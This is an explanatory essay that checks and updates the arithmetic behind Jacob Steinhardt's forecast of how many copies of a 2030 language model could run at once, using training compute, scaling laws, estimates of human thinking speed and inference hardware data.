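# Steinhardt's GPT-2030 estimate of how many AI copies could run in parallel

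## What the estimate claims and how it works for GPT-3

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecasts the large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that companies will be training in 2030. Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, posted it on his blog Bounded Regret on 7 June 2023. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, he also runs Transluce, an AI research lab he co-founded.

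Much of Steinhardt's post is about skills such as coding, hacking and mathematics, but one part estimates how many copies of a model could run at once and how much work they could do. A trained model is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Steinhardt estimated that whoever trains a leading model in 2030 will have enough computing power for it to do 1.8 million years of work at human thinking speed. His range of 0.4 to 10 million years runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his predictions, so he sees an even chance that the true figure lies outside it. He added that the range is probably too narrow because he had only worked through his main scenario. He also estimated that the owner could run at least about a million copies at the same time, each working about 5 times as fast as a human (range 0.5 to 20).

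Steinhardt measured the past rate of progress, extended it, and then asked what might speed it up or slow it down. He preferred this to the common approach of taking today's best system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable, which tends to produce forecasts that are too low in a fast-moving field. "GPT2030" is his name for the hypothetical system he projected from these trends. His estimate of the number of copies starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 in enough detail for anyone to redo the calculation.

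### Tokens, passes and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Steinhardt counts 1.33 tokens per word. The model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the text so far. GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them. A forward pass is one run of this calculation for one token. The model writes by making one pass after another, adding a token each time.

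A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Developers use FLOP for training and inference. Training is the long process of adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts text well, and inference is running the finished model. Here, a copy means one running instance of the model working on its own stream of text.

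### Why the trainer can run so many copies

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. A single copy going through them at human speed would need more than 1,100 years, so developers process many stretches of text at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) typically used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per parameter update. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used sequences of 2,048 tokens, starting with about sixteen at a time and increasing the number during training. Each sequence is a separate stream of text going through the same parameters, so training a model already involves running many copies of it in parallel.

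An organisation with enough chips to train a model can use them to run many copies of it once training ends, and the compute used in training gives a rough lower bound on how many it could run. Steinhardt considers this bound somewhat conservative, since the organisation could buy or rent more chips afterwards, perhaps enough for ten times as many copies. The organisation may choose to run fewer, because chips that are training the next model can't also run this one.

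Karnofsky (2022) made the same argument before Steinhardt, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He applied it to the first AI system able to do whatever a human can do remotely from a computer, and concluded that its makers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is far above Steinhardt's 1.8 million, partly because he assumed a training run a hundred times larger than the one Steinhardt expects in 2030. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a developer could repurpose its training resources to run millions of instances of a powerful model, a number he matched to the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies that would own such a cluster.

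### The calculation for GPT-3

Steinhardt calls the ratio of training cost to running cost the "training overhang". For GPT-3 he needed two numbers: about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train the model, and about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one forward pass. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of tokens that the training budget could have paid for if OpenAI had spent it on running the model:

3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, or 900 billion.

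To turn tokens into years he needed a human speed. He took 380 words a minute, which at 1.33 tokens a word is about 500 tokens a minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a human-year comes to about 263 million tokens, and

9 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2.63 × 10⁸ ≈ 3,400 human-years.

OpenAI could thus have run 3,400 copies of GPT-3 at human speed for a year, or half as many for two years. A year here means running continuously, including nights and weekends. The estimate measures only how much text the copies would produce, not whether that text is worth a year of a person's labour.

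### Three times the training data

There is a quicker way to the same result, and it shows what the estimate really depends on.

In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter for every token.

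Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Training costs about 6 × N × D and running the model costs 2 × N per token, so the training budget buys

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

With the compute used to train a model, a developer can run the finished model for about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 900 billion, matching the longer calculation. This only confirms the arithmetic, because Brown and colleagues calculated their figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP from the same rule rather than measuring it on the hardware.

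N cancels out because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The overhang therefore depends only on the amount of training data, at about one human-year for every 88 million training tokens. This means a small model can have a much larger overhang than a big one trained with similar compute. For example, *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, not much more than GPT-3's. It has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on 120 times as much data, so by this rule its overhang is about 410,000 human-years, against 3,400 for GPT-3. The overhang doesn't measure how good those years are, so comparing two models by overhang alone makes little sense unless they are about equally capable.

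The factor of 6 is still standard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *ÜberWeb* both use it. But newer models complicate the rule.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, another model in the *ÜberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. The compute needed then depends on the number of active parameters, which cancels as before because it is a factor in both training and running compute.

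Long texts cause a larger error. The 2N figure leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, and attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the extra compute as a fraction of 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers it uses to represent each token). GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and handled 2,048 tokens, so attention adds about 1.4%, which is small enough to ignore. For a model of the same width working through texts of 100,000 tokens, it would add nearly 70%. If its developers had trained that model on short texts, the compute used for training would be enough to process fewer than two tokens for each training token, instead of three.

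Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. The model writes answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2N FLOP for writing each token and 6N for learning from it, plus another 2N if the developers also run the text through a reference copy of the model. The total is 8N or 10N, so each training token takes as much compute as generating four or five tokens when the model is run.

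None of these moves the answer by much more than a factor of two.

### How fast does a human think?

The choice of 380 words a minute can change the estimate much more. Steinhardt took speeds of 300 words a minute for reading and 160 for speaking from the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton. He put listening at around 400, since people can follow speech played at two or three times the normal rate. For thought itself, he used a study of inner speech that reported two very different rates, 380 and about 4,200. Most of the five numbers fall between 300 and 400, so he settled on 380.

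The table applies each speed to GPT-3's 900 billion tokens, at 1.33 tokens a word.

| Human activity | Words a minute | GPT-3's overhang in human-years |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 8,000 |
| Reading | 300 | 4,300 |
| Inner speech, abbreviated | 380 | 3,400 |
| Listening | about 400 | 3,200 |
| Inner speech, expanded into full sentences | about 4,200 | 310 |

The number of tokens per word matters much less. The estimate assumes 1.33, though Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 would be more realistic. The training text used by Kaplan and colleagues had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 1.41 tokens per word. Using that ratio would lower the estimate by about 6%, and using 2 would lower it by a third.

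The last row is therefore the one to worry about. It comes from Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech*, which Steinhardt dates to 2016, though 1990 appears to be right. Korba had people solve verbal problems silently while electrodes picked up the faint activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards they reported the inner speech they had used, which came in fragments, and then expanded the fragments into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The lower rate comes from the fragments, and the higher rate is the length of the full statement divided by the short time the solution took.

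Any figure in words a minute is at best a loose measure of thinking. Nobody silently recites whole sentences at 4,200 words a minute. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to produce sentences both aloud and in their heads, and the silent ones were only slightly faster. Psychologists disagree about how abbreviated inner speech normally is. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes a scale from condensed forms, which keep the meaning but lose most of the sound and grammar, to expanded forms that resemble a voice, and it cites experiments on speaking rates that support each side of the dispute. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) report that inner speech in adults ranges from near constant to nonexistent.

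The 4,200 figure, which counts the words in a thought once someone has written it out, may still be the better measure here, because the estimate uses human speed to convert a model's text into human thinking time. If a model has to spell out in full sentences what a person thinks in a few fragments, then a minute of human thought takes about eleven times as many tokens as Steinhardt assumed. He noted that language models are wordy, and that further training might fix some of this, but it isn't clear that they could become as terse as human thought. On the other hand, he pointed out that models often write things, such as code or arguments with references, that a person would produce much more slowly than 380 words a minute. Korba's subjects were also solving short verbal puzzles, so their rate may not hold over a whole year of thinking.

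Still, the higher rate would reduce GPT-3's 3,400 human-years to about 310, and the 1.8 million for 2030 to about 160,000. The 2030 figure would then be well below Steinhardt's range, which reflects his uncertainty about training compute and data, with human speed held fixed.

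## Projecting the calculation to 2030

To project from GPT-3 to 2030, Steinhardt estimates how much compute the largest training run will use by then and how its developers will divide it between a bigger model and more data. The division matters because the overhang depends only on the data. His calculation, in an appendix to his post, gives 2.5 million human-years, which he lowers to 1.8 million because developers may run short of text.

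### Training compute in 2030

Steinhardt combined two forecasts. One came from Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. In 2022 they compiled the training compute of more than a hundred milestone models going back to 1952. Training compute had doubled about every 20 months before the deep-learning era, which they date from 2010, and every six months since. That is far faster than the economy grows, so budgets would eventually fail to keep up.

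Besiroglu and colleagues considered three scenarios in which the fast trend lasts about 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how quickly computing gets cheaper, and weighted them 75%, 20% and 5%. They then simulated 10,000 paths. For each path, they took growth rates from a random resampling of the data and drew a date for the slowdown, with growth moving gradually from the fast rate towards the slow one. The median path reached 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, with a range of 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹. They stressed that this was a projection of past trends and not their best guess about the future.

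Steinhardt gives the top of that range as 3.0 × 10³⁰, which is ten times too high. The error doesn't affect his estimate, because he used only the central figure.

His other forecast, 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the start of 2031, appears to come from Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), a question on a site that pools its users' predictions. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 20. Steinhardt took their geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

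√(4.7 × 10²⁸ × 2.3 × 10²⁷) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

or about 33,000 times the compute that trained GPT-3.

### Why the overhang grows with the square root of compute

A developer with more compute can train a bigger model, train on more text, or both. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the best results come from increasing both in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Training compute is proportional to model size times data, so under this "compute-optimal" scaling each grows with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer can train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Running that model takes only ten times as much compute, so its overhang is ten times larger.

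The square root of 33,000 is about 180, and 180 times GPT-3's 3,400 human-years is about 620,000.

GPT-3 was a poor starting point because OpenAI built it before the Chinchilla result and made it too big for its data, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Steinhardt estimated that the ideal model for the same compute budget would have been a quarter of the size. It could have trained on four times as much text, which would have made its overhang four times larger. He assumed that developers in 2030 won't repeat the mistake, so he multiplied by 4 and got 2.5 million human-years.

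One can check this without starting from GPT-3 at all. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training then costs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, and setting this equal to 10²⁸ gives

N ≈ 9.1 trillion parameters and D ≈ 180 trillion tokens.

At one human-year for every 88 million training tokens, that is 2.1 million human-years. Most of the difference from Steinhardt's 2.5 million arises because he treated GPT-3 as 4 times too big, while the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives about 3.4.

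The square root also makes the estimate fairly insensitive to the choice of forecast. Using Epoch's forecast alone would have roughly doubled Steinhardt's answer, and using Metaculus's alone would have roughly halved it.

To account for uncertainty in training compute, Steinhardt gave a range of 0.8 to 9 million human-years. He based it on the middle half of the Metaculus predictions, which runs from 5 million to 660 million petaFLOPS-days. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Putting those limits directly into the formula gives about 0.5 to 6 million human-years. Steinhardt seems to have kept the width of the Metaculus range and centred it on his own, higher estimate.

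### Running short of text

All of this assumes that developers can find 180 trillion tokens worth training on. Steinhardt therefore worked out what might happen if they can't.

His pessimistic case relies on Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, by 2026, but would not run out of ordinary web pages before 2030. If high-quality text were the only useful kind, datasets would grow just 8-fold by 2030, and so would the overhang. Even with the extra factor of 4, that comes to about 110,000 human-years. Steinhardt thought this too pessimistic, and he was right, because it implies a training set of about 10 trillion tokens, and the small Qwen3 model from the previous section was already trained on 36 trillion.

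In the optimistic case, models write their own training data. Steinhardt's example is a 2022 method by Jiaxin Huang and colleagues, in which a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each question and then trains on some of them. He assumed that it keeps 5. Writing the chains takes 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4 forward passes for each one kept, and the backward pass takes as much compute as 2 more, for a total of 8.4. Ordinary training takes 3, so training on this data takes 2.8 times as much compute.

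With a fixed budget, more expensive data means a smaller model and less data, each by a factor of √2.8 ≈ 1.7. The smaller model is cheaper to run, so the same budget buys 1.7 times as many tokens, and the overhang grows 300-fold instead of 180-fold. (Steinhardt left out the forward pass that comes before each backward pass in training. Including it would make this about 320-fold.)

His own guess was an increase of somewhere between 12-fold and 200-fold, with 100-fold as the central estimate. He wrote that this yields about 1.8 million human-years, but it doesn't quite:

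3,400 × 4 × 100 ≈ 1.4 million.

Getting 1.8 million would take an increase of about 130-fold. Steinhardt doesn't show the multiplication, so it's hard to tell whether he rounded somewhere or made a further adjustment. The gap is a factor of 1.3, which is small compared with the factor of 25 between the ends of his final range, 0.4 to 10 million. He set that range by judgement, widening the earlier one to allow for departures from the Chinchilla rule.

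At three tokens of output per training token, 1.8 million human-years requires about 160 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that the world's stock of public human-written text is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Steinhardt's central estimate therefore requires more text than exists if the low figure is right, and about a sixth of the stock if the high figure is right. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Repeated tokens add as much to the overhang as new ones because they take just as much compute to process, although the model learns less from them.

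### Why other estimates are larger

Karnofsky estimated on Cold Takes that several hundred million copies could run for a year each. His estimate follows a 2020 report on "biological anchors", in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Karnofsky imagined such a system arriving around 2036. Steinhardt cites Karnofsky's estimate as 100 million copies and says it assumes a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP.

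If 10³⁰ FLOP is enough to run one copy for 300 million years, that copy must use about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. This is close to the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that Steinhardt's hypothetical model would need to run 9.1 trillion parameters at 500 tokens a minute. The two estimates therefore roughly agree on the compute needed per copy, and most of the gap between them comes from the hundredfold difference in training compute.

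Cotra and Steinhardt disagree about whether using more compute to train a model also raises the compute needed to run it. Cotra bases the compute needed to run a model on estimates of how much computation a brain performs, so that figure doesn't rise with training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule it does rise, because a developer with a hundred times the training compute builds a model ten times as large. Steinhardt therefore replied that 10³⁰ FLOP should give about 18 million human-years, ten times his own estimate, and that 100 million seemed a bit high.

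Which approach is better depends on the question. Cotra asked about a system that matches a human, while Steinhardt forecast whatever model the leading developer trains in 2030. If a system that matches a human needs only about as much computation as a brain, developers might keep it that size and use the rest of their compute to train it for longer.

He also mentions Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on the speed of AI progress also gives a larger number for a similar quantity. Steinhardt guessed that his estimate differs from Cotra's and Davidson's mainly because of how he handles the shortage of text. That can't be the main reason for at least one of the gaps, since Karnofsky's version of Cotra's estimate is more than a hundred times Steinhardt's, and the shortage cuts Steinhardt's projected increase by less than half, from 180-fold to 100-fold.

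### Where the inputs stand in late 2026

Training compute has grown faster than Steinhardt's sources expected. Besiroglu and colleagues projected 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, with 1.4 × 10²⁶ at the top of their range. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, but several leading companies don't publish their training compute, so there may well be larger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

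Forecasts for 2030 have risen too. In a later snapshot of what appears to be the Metaculus question Steinhardt used, the median is 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times the figure he quoted. *AI in 2030* extends the trend to 10²⁹ FLOP. In an August 2024 study of physical limits, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by electricity and then by chip production. That run would use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but only about 200 times the power (around 6 gigawatts, against 27 megawatts), because the study assumed more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training.

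The table applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to each of these amounts of compute, before any adjustment for scarce text.

| Training compute | FLOP | Parameters (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Human-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 | 41 | 470,000 |
| Metaculus, as Steinhardt quoted it | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 | 88 | 1.0 million |
| Steinhardt's figure for 2030 | 10²⁸ | 9.1 | 180 | 2.1 million |
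| Besiroglu and colleagues, for 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 20 | 400 | 4.5 million |
| *AI in 2030* | 10²⁹ | 29 | 580 | 6.6 million |
| Epoch AI's feasible run for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 | 820 | 9.3 million |
| Karnofsky, following Cotra | 10³⁰ | 91 | 1,800 | 21 million |

All the forecasts for 2030 fall within Steinhardt's range of 0.4 to 10 million, but his estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest training run now looks low. If the largest run at the end of 2026 uses as much compute as Grok 4 did, compute would only have to grow about 2.1 times a year to reach 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030. Reaching 10²⁹ would take growth of nearly 4 times a year, still slower than the recent trend.

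There are good reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training compute, so the largest runs can stay on trend only by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI warns that the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. According to another Epoch AI analysis, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

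Funding may also limit the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a median scenario in which compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In its conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off at $30 billion. With the same chips and length of training, that would cut the largest run to about a seventh of the median, or very roughly 10²⁸ FLOP if the median is near 10²⁹. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. But the training systems it projects for 2028 could already train models with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

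Companies might also decide that they don't need such large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy investment in more efficient training methods. It also reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Still, 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute now looks more like the result of a slowdown than a central forecast. Raising only that figure, to 10²⁹, would increase Steinhardt's estimate from 1.8 million parallel copies to about 5.7 million. That increase is probably too big, because a compute-optimal run would then need 580 trillion tokens instead of 180 trillion, and the shortage of text would matter more.

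### Smaller models and reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 405B offers a test of the method on a real model. Meta released it in July 2024 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It uses all 405 billion of them for every token, so a forward pass costs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives

4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 190,000 human-years.

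Steinhardt's method, scaled up from GPT-3 with the factor of 4 but no discount for scarce text, predicts about 150,000 copies for that much compute. The real number is higher because Meta used about 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio.

Many developers go much further, as Qwen3-1.7B's did, because a small model is cheaper to serve to customers. Halving a model's size while keeping its training compute the same doubles its training data and therefore the overhang, but the model is less capable than one the same compute could have produced.

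Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are also best trained on more data. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that the best ratio for very sparse models may be as high as 240 training tokens per active parameter. At 10²⁸ FLOP, that would mean an overhang of 7.2 million human-years instead of 2.1 million, but it would also take about 630 trillion tokens. Developers who can't find that many would have to repeat data or put the compute into a larger model, which would lower the overhang.

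Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because the model generates most of the text it learns from. *AI in 2030* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, whose developers turned an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers into trillions of tokens of training text. If a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on initial training, and the model stays the same size, the overhang doubles. If total compute is fixed at 10²⁸ FLOP and half of it goes to reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal model for initial training is smaller by a factor of √2, and the overhang rises from 2.1 to 2.9 million human-years.

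It is unclear how far that share can rise. According to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said early that year that they could sustain their pace of scaling reinforcement learning for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

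## Turning years of work into copies running at once

The 1.8 million human-years are the total work that a fixed number of FLOP can produce. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how many FLOP per second the owner's chips deliver. To convert the total into a number of copies, we need to know how long the chips take to perform all those FLOP.

Steinhardt takes the answer from the training run itself. If a cluster needed T years to get through the training FLOP, it needs another T years to get through the same number of FLOP running the finished model. This assumes equal utilisation, meaning that the chips reach the same share of their maximum speed in both jobs. Then

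copies at human speed = 1.8 million human-years ÷ T years.

Steinhardt assumed that training lasts less than 1.2 years, citing Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a longer run would lose out to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Dividing 1.8 million years of work by 1.2 years gives at least 1.5 million copies, which he rounded down to "~1 million".

A shorter run means more copies, because getting through the same FLOP in less time takes a faster cluster.

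| Length of training run | Copies at human speed | Copies at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| 6 months | 3.6 million | 720,000 |
| 3 months | 7.2 million | 1.4 million |
| 2.4 months | 9 million | 1.8 million |

Steinhardt also wrote that the model could do all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, since each copy works 5 times as fast as a human. The budget covers that much work, but 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed produce as much text as 9 million at human speed, and the training cluster can produce text at that rate only if training took 2.4 months or less. If training took 1.2 years, the owner would need six times as many chips. Steinhardt did say that an owner might find ten times as many, which would be enough, but he didn't make the 2.4-month figure conditional on having them.

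Steinhardt's two headline numbers, a million copies and 5 times human speed, are also compatible only if the training run lasts no more than about 4.3 months or some extra hardware is available.

### Trading copies for speed

The factor of 5 is a forecast of how fast one copy will write when the owner sets up the chips to maximize throughput, the total tokens per second across all copies. In April 2023 Steinhardt's collaborator Lev McKinney measured GPT-4 at 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly human speed, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo at 1,641. Bigger models tend to be slower, but better chips and software make them faster. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still "very uncertain" how these effects would balance out.

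An owner can make each copy faster by accepting lower throughput. Under Steinhardt's rule, making each copy k² times faster cuts throughput by a factor of k, so the number of copies falls by a factor of k³.

The rule comes from how chips multiply matrices, which is most of the work in a forward pass. Each chip multiplies a rectangular block of parameters by the numbers for a batch of tokens. Suppose the owner shrinks both sides of the block and the batch size by a factor of k, and spreads the blocks over more chips. Each chip then does 1/k³ as much arithmetic per step but fetches 1/k² as much data from memory. If fetching already took about as long as the arithmetic, it now determines how long each step takes, which is 1/k² of the original time. Each chip therefore does 1/k as much arithmetic per second.

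Splitting the model across more machines loses little efficiency until fetching data from memory becomes the bottleneck. Steinhardt calculated that GPT-3 could go from one machine with 8 of Nvidia's A100 chips to 72 such machines before reaching that point. He expected this to make the model about 30 times faster, with the rest of the potential gain lost to overhead. Newer chips tend to allow less splitting, because their arithmetic has sped up more than their memory.

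With k = 5, each copy becomes 25 times faster, going from 5 to 125 times human speed. The number of copies falls by a factor of 5³ = 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400.

The first version of Steinhardt's post said 360,000. Tom Davidson spotted the error, a commenter on the forum LessWrong passed it on with the remark that it amounted to free compute, and Steinhardt replied that he had fixed it. Some copies of the post still have the old figure. One can check the correction by comparing throughput:

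- 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed match 9 million at human speed.
- 14,400 copies at 125 times match 1.8 million, a fifth as many, as the rule requires.
- 360,000 copies at 125 times would match 45 million.

The mistake seems to come from confusing the total amount of work with the rate of work. At a fifth of the throughput, the training compute is enough for 360,000 human-years of work, but the chips would need 2.4 months to do it. In three days they would do 14,400 human-years. Even that assumes the fast cluster in the last row of the table. If the training run had taken 1.2 years, the owner could run only 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed.

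### Counting users instead

Steinhardt also reaches a million copies by using the number of simultaneous users instead of training compute. If a million people are using a model at the same moment, its owner must have enough chips to run a million copies.

ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, which comes to about 50,000 person-days of text every day, or 50,000 copies writing around the clock at human speed. He thought future systems could plausibly have 20 times as many users, which would give a million copies. That would be around 250 million daily users, compared with Facebook's 2 billion.

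Usage has since grown a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's users at around a billion, so Steinhardt's condition holds if a quarter of them use it on a given day. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, which probably includes both the tokens its models read and those they write. If they read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 130 million a second, the same amount that 16 million copies would write at human speed.

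Many of those tokens are presumably short search summaries, and some may come from small, cheap models. A company can therefore run more than a million copies long before it has a model like the one Steinhardt forecast.

### Reading, writing and memory

Dividing FLOP per second by FLOP per token overstates a chip's throughput because real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, especially when a model is generating text.

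When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together. The chips fetch each parameter from memory once and use it for all of those tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads. When the model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next. For every token, the chips fetch the parameters again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, therefore limits how fast the model writes.

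Epoch AI calculated this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Fetching the parameters to write 1,000 tokens takes about 0.87 seconds, whether there is one user or several hundred. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, each user's cache adds about 0.0005 seconds.

Running one copy therefore takes nearly as long as running a hundred, and the low cost per copy in Steinhardt's calculation depends on running them in large batches. Larger batches stop helping once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, which happens at about 870 users per rack, or about 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

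Epoch AI then applied the model to every GB200 and GB300 chip in the world at the end of 2025. These 3.4 million "Blackwell" chips had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each user had to get at least 35 tokens a second, or 4.2 times human speed. Each request involved reading 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens and then writing 1,000.

The calculation included two common techniques. Chips can process one user's prompt while generating text for another, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. A small "draft" model can predict several tokens ahead, so that the large model only has to check them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that the second technique raises throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

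To account for what the theory leaves out, Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of the earlier Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second with the shortest prompts.

The total came to between 500 million and 20 billion written tokens a second, depending on the length of the prompts. At 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second, that is

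60 million to 2.4 billion copies at human speed.

At the required 35 tokens a second, at most 14 million to 570 million copies could run at once, depending on context length. That 40-fold difference from context length alone is wider than Steinhardt's whole range for human-years.

The low end may be too pessimistic for agents, models that work through a task in many steps. It is based on the model reading 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes, but an agent in a long session can often reuse its cache. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose benchmark Epoch AI used, notes that tests with fixed prompt lengths omit this reuse. However, stored caches fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of them to slower memory. By Epoch AI's figures, a cache for 128,000 tokens would take up about 4.5 gigabytes, so about 110 such caches need as much memory as the model itself.

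Memory also affects how fast capacity grows. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis, that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li used a new index that rates chips on their memory and the connections between them as well as on FLOP per second. A projection from FLOP alone would have underestimated that year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, so compounding that factor to 2030 would be a mistake.

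The weak point in the estimate of 1.5 million copies is the assumption that a cluster reaches the same share of its maximum FLOP per second when running the model as in training. If it reaches 40% in training but only 10% when running the model, the number falls to 375,000.

### Does the training hardware become free?

The 1.5 million estimate also assumes that the owner switches the whole training cluster to running the finished model. AI companies don't seem to do this.

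Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference and half to research and development. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. So when a training run ends, OpenAI has plenty of other work for those chips, and it already needs a large stock of chips to serve its users.

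OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their chips from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Steinhardt's argument that the trainer "will still have those resources" therefore depends on rental contracts, although renting makes it easier to add chips temporarily.

A better way to count copies is to start from the chips that a company uses for inference. Half of OpenAI's stock is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, each with a maximum of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assume 10% utilisation and a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Then

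870,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 435 million tokens a second,

or about 50 million copies at human speed.

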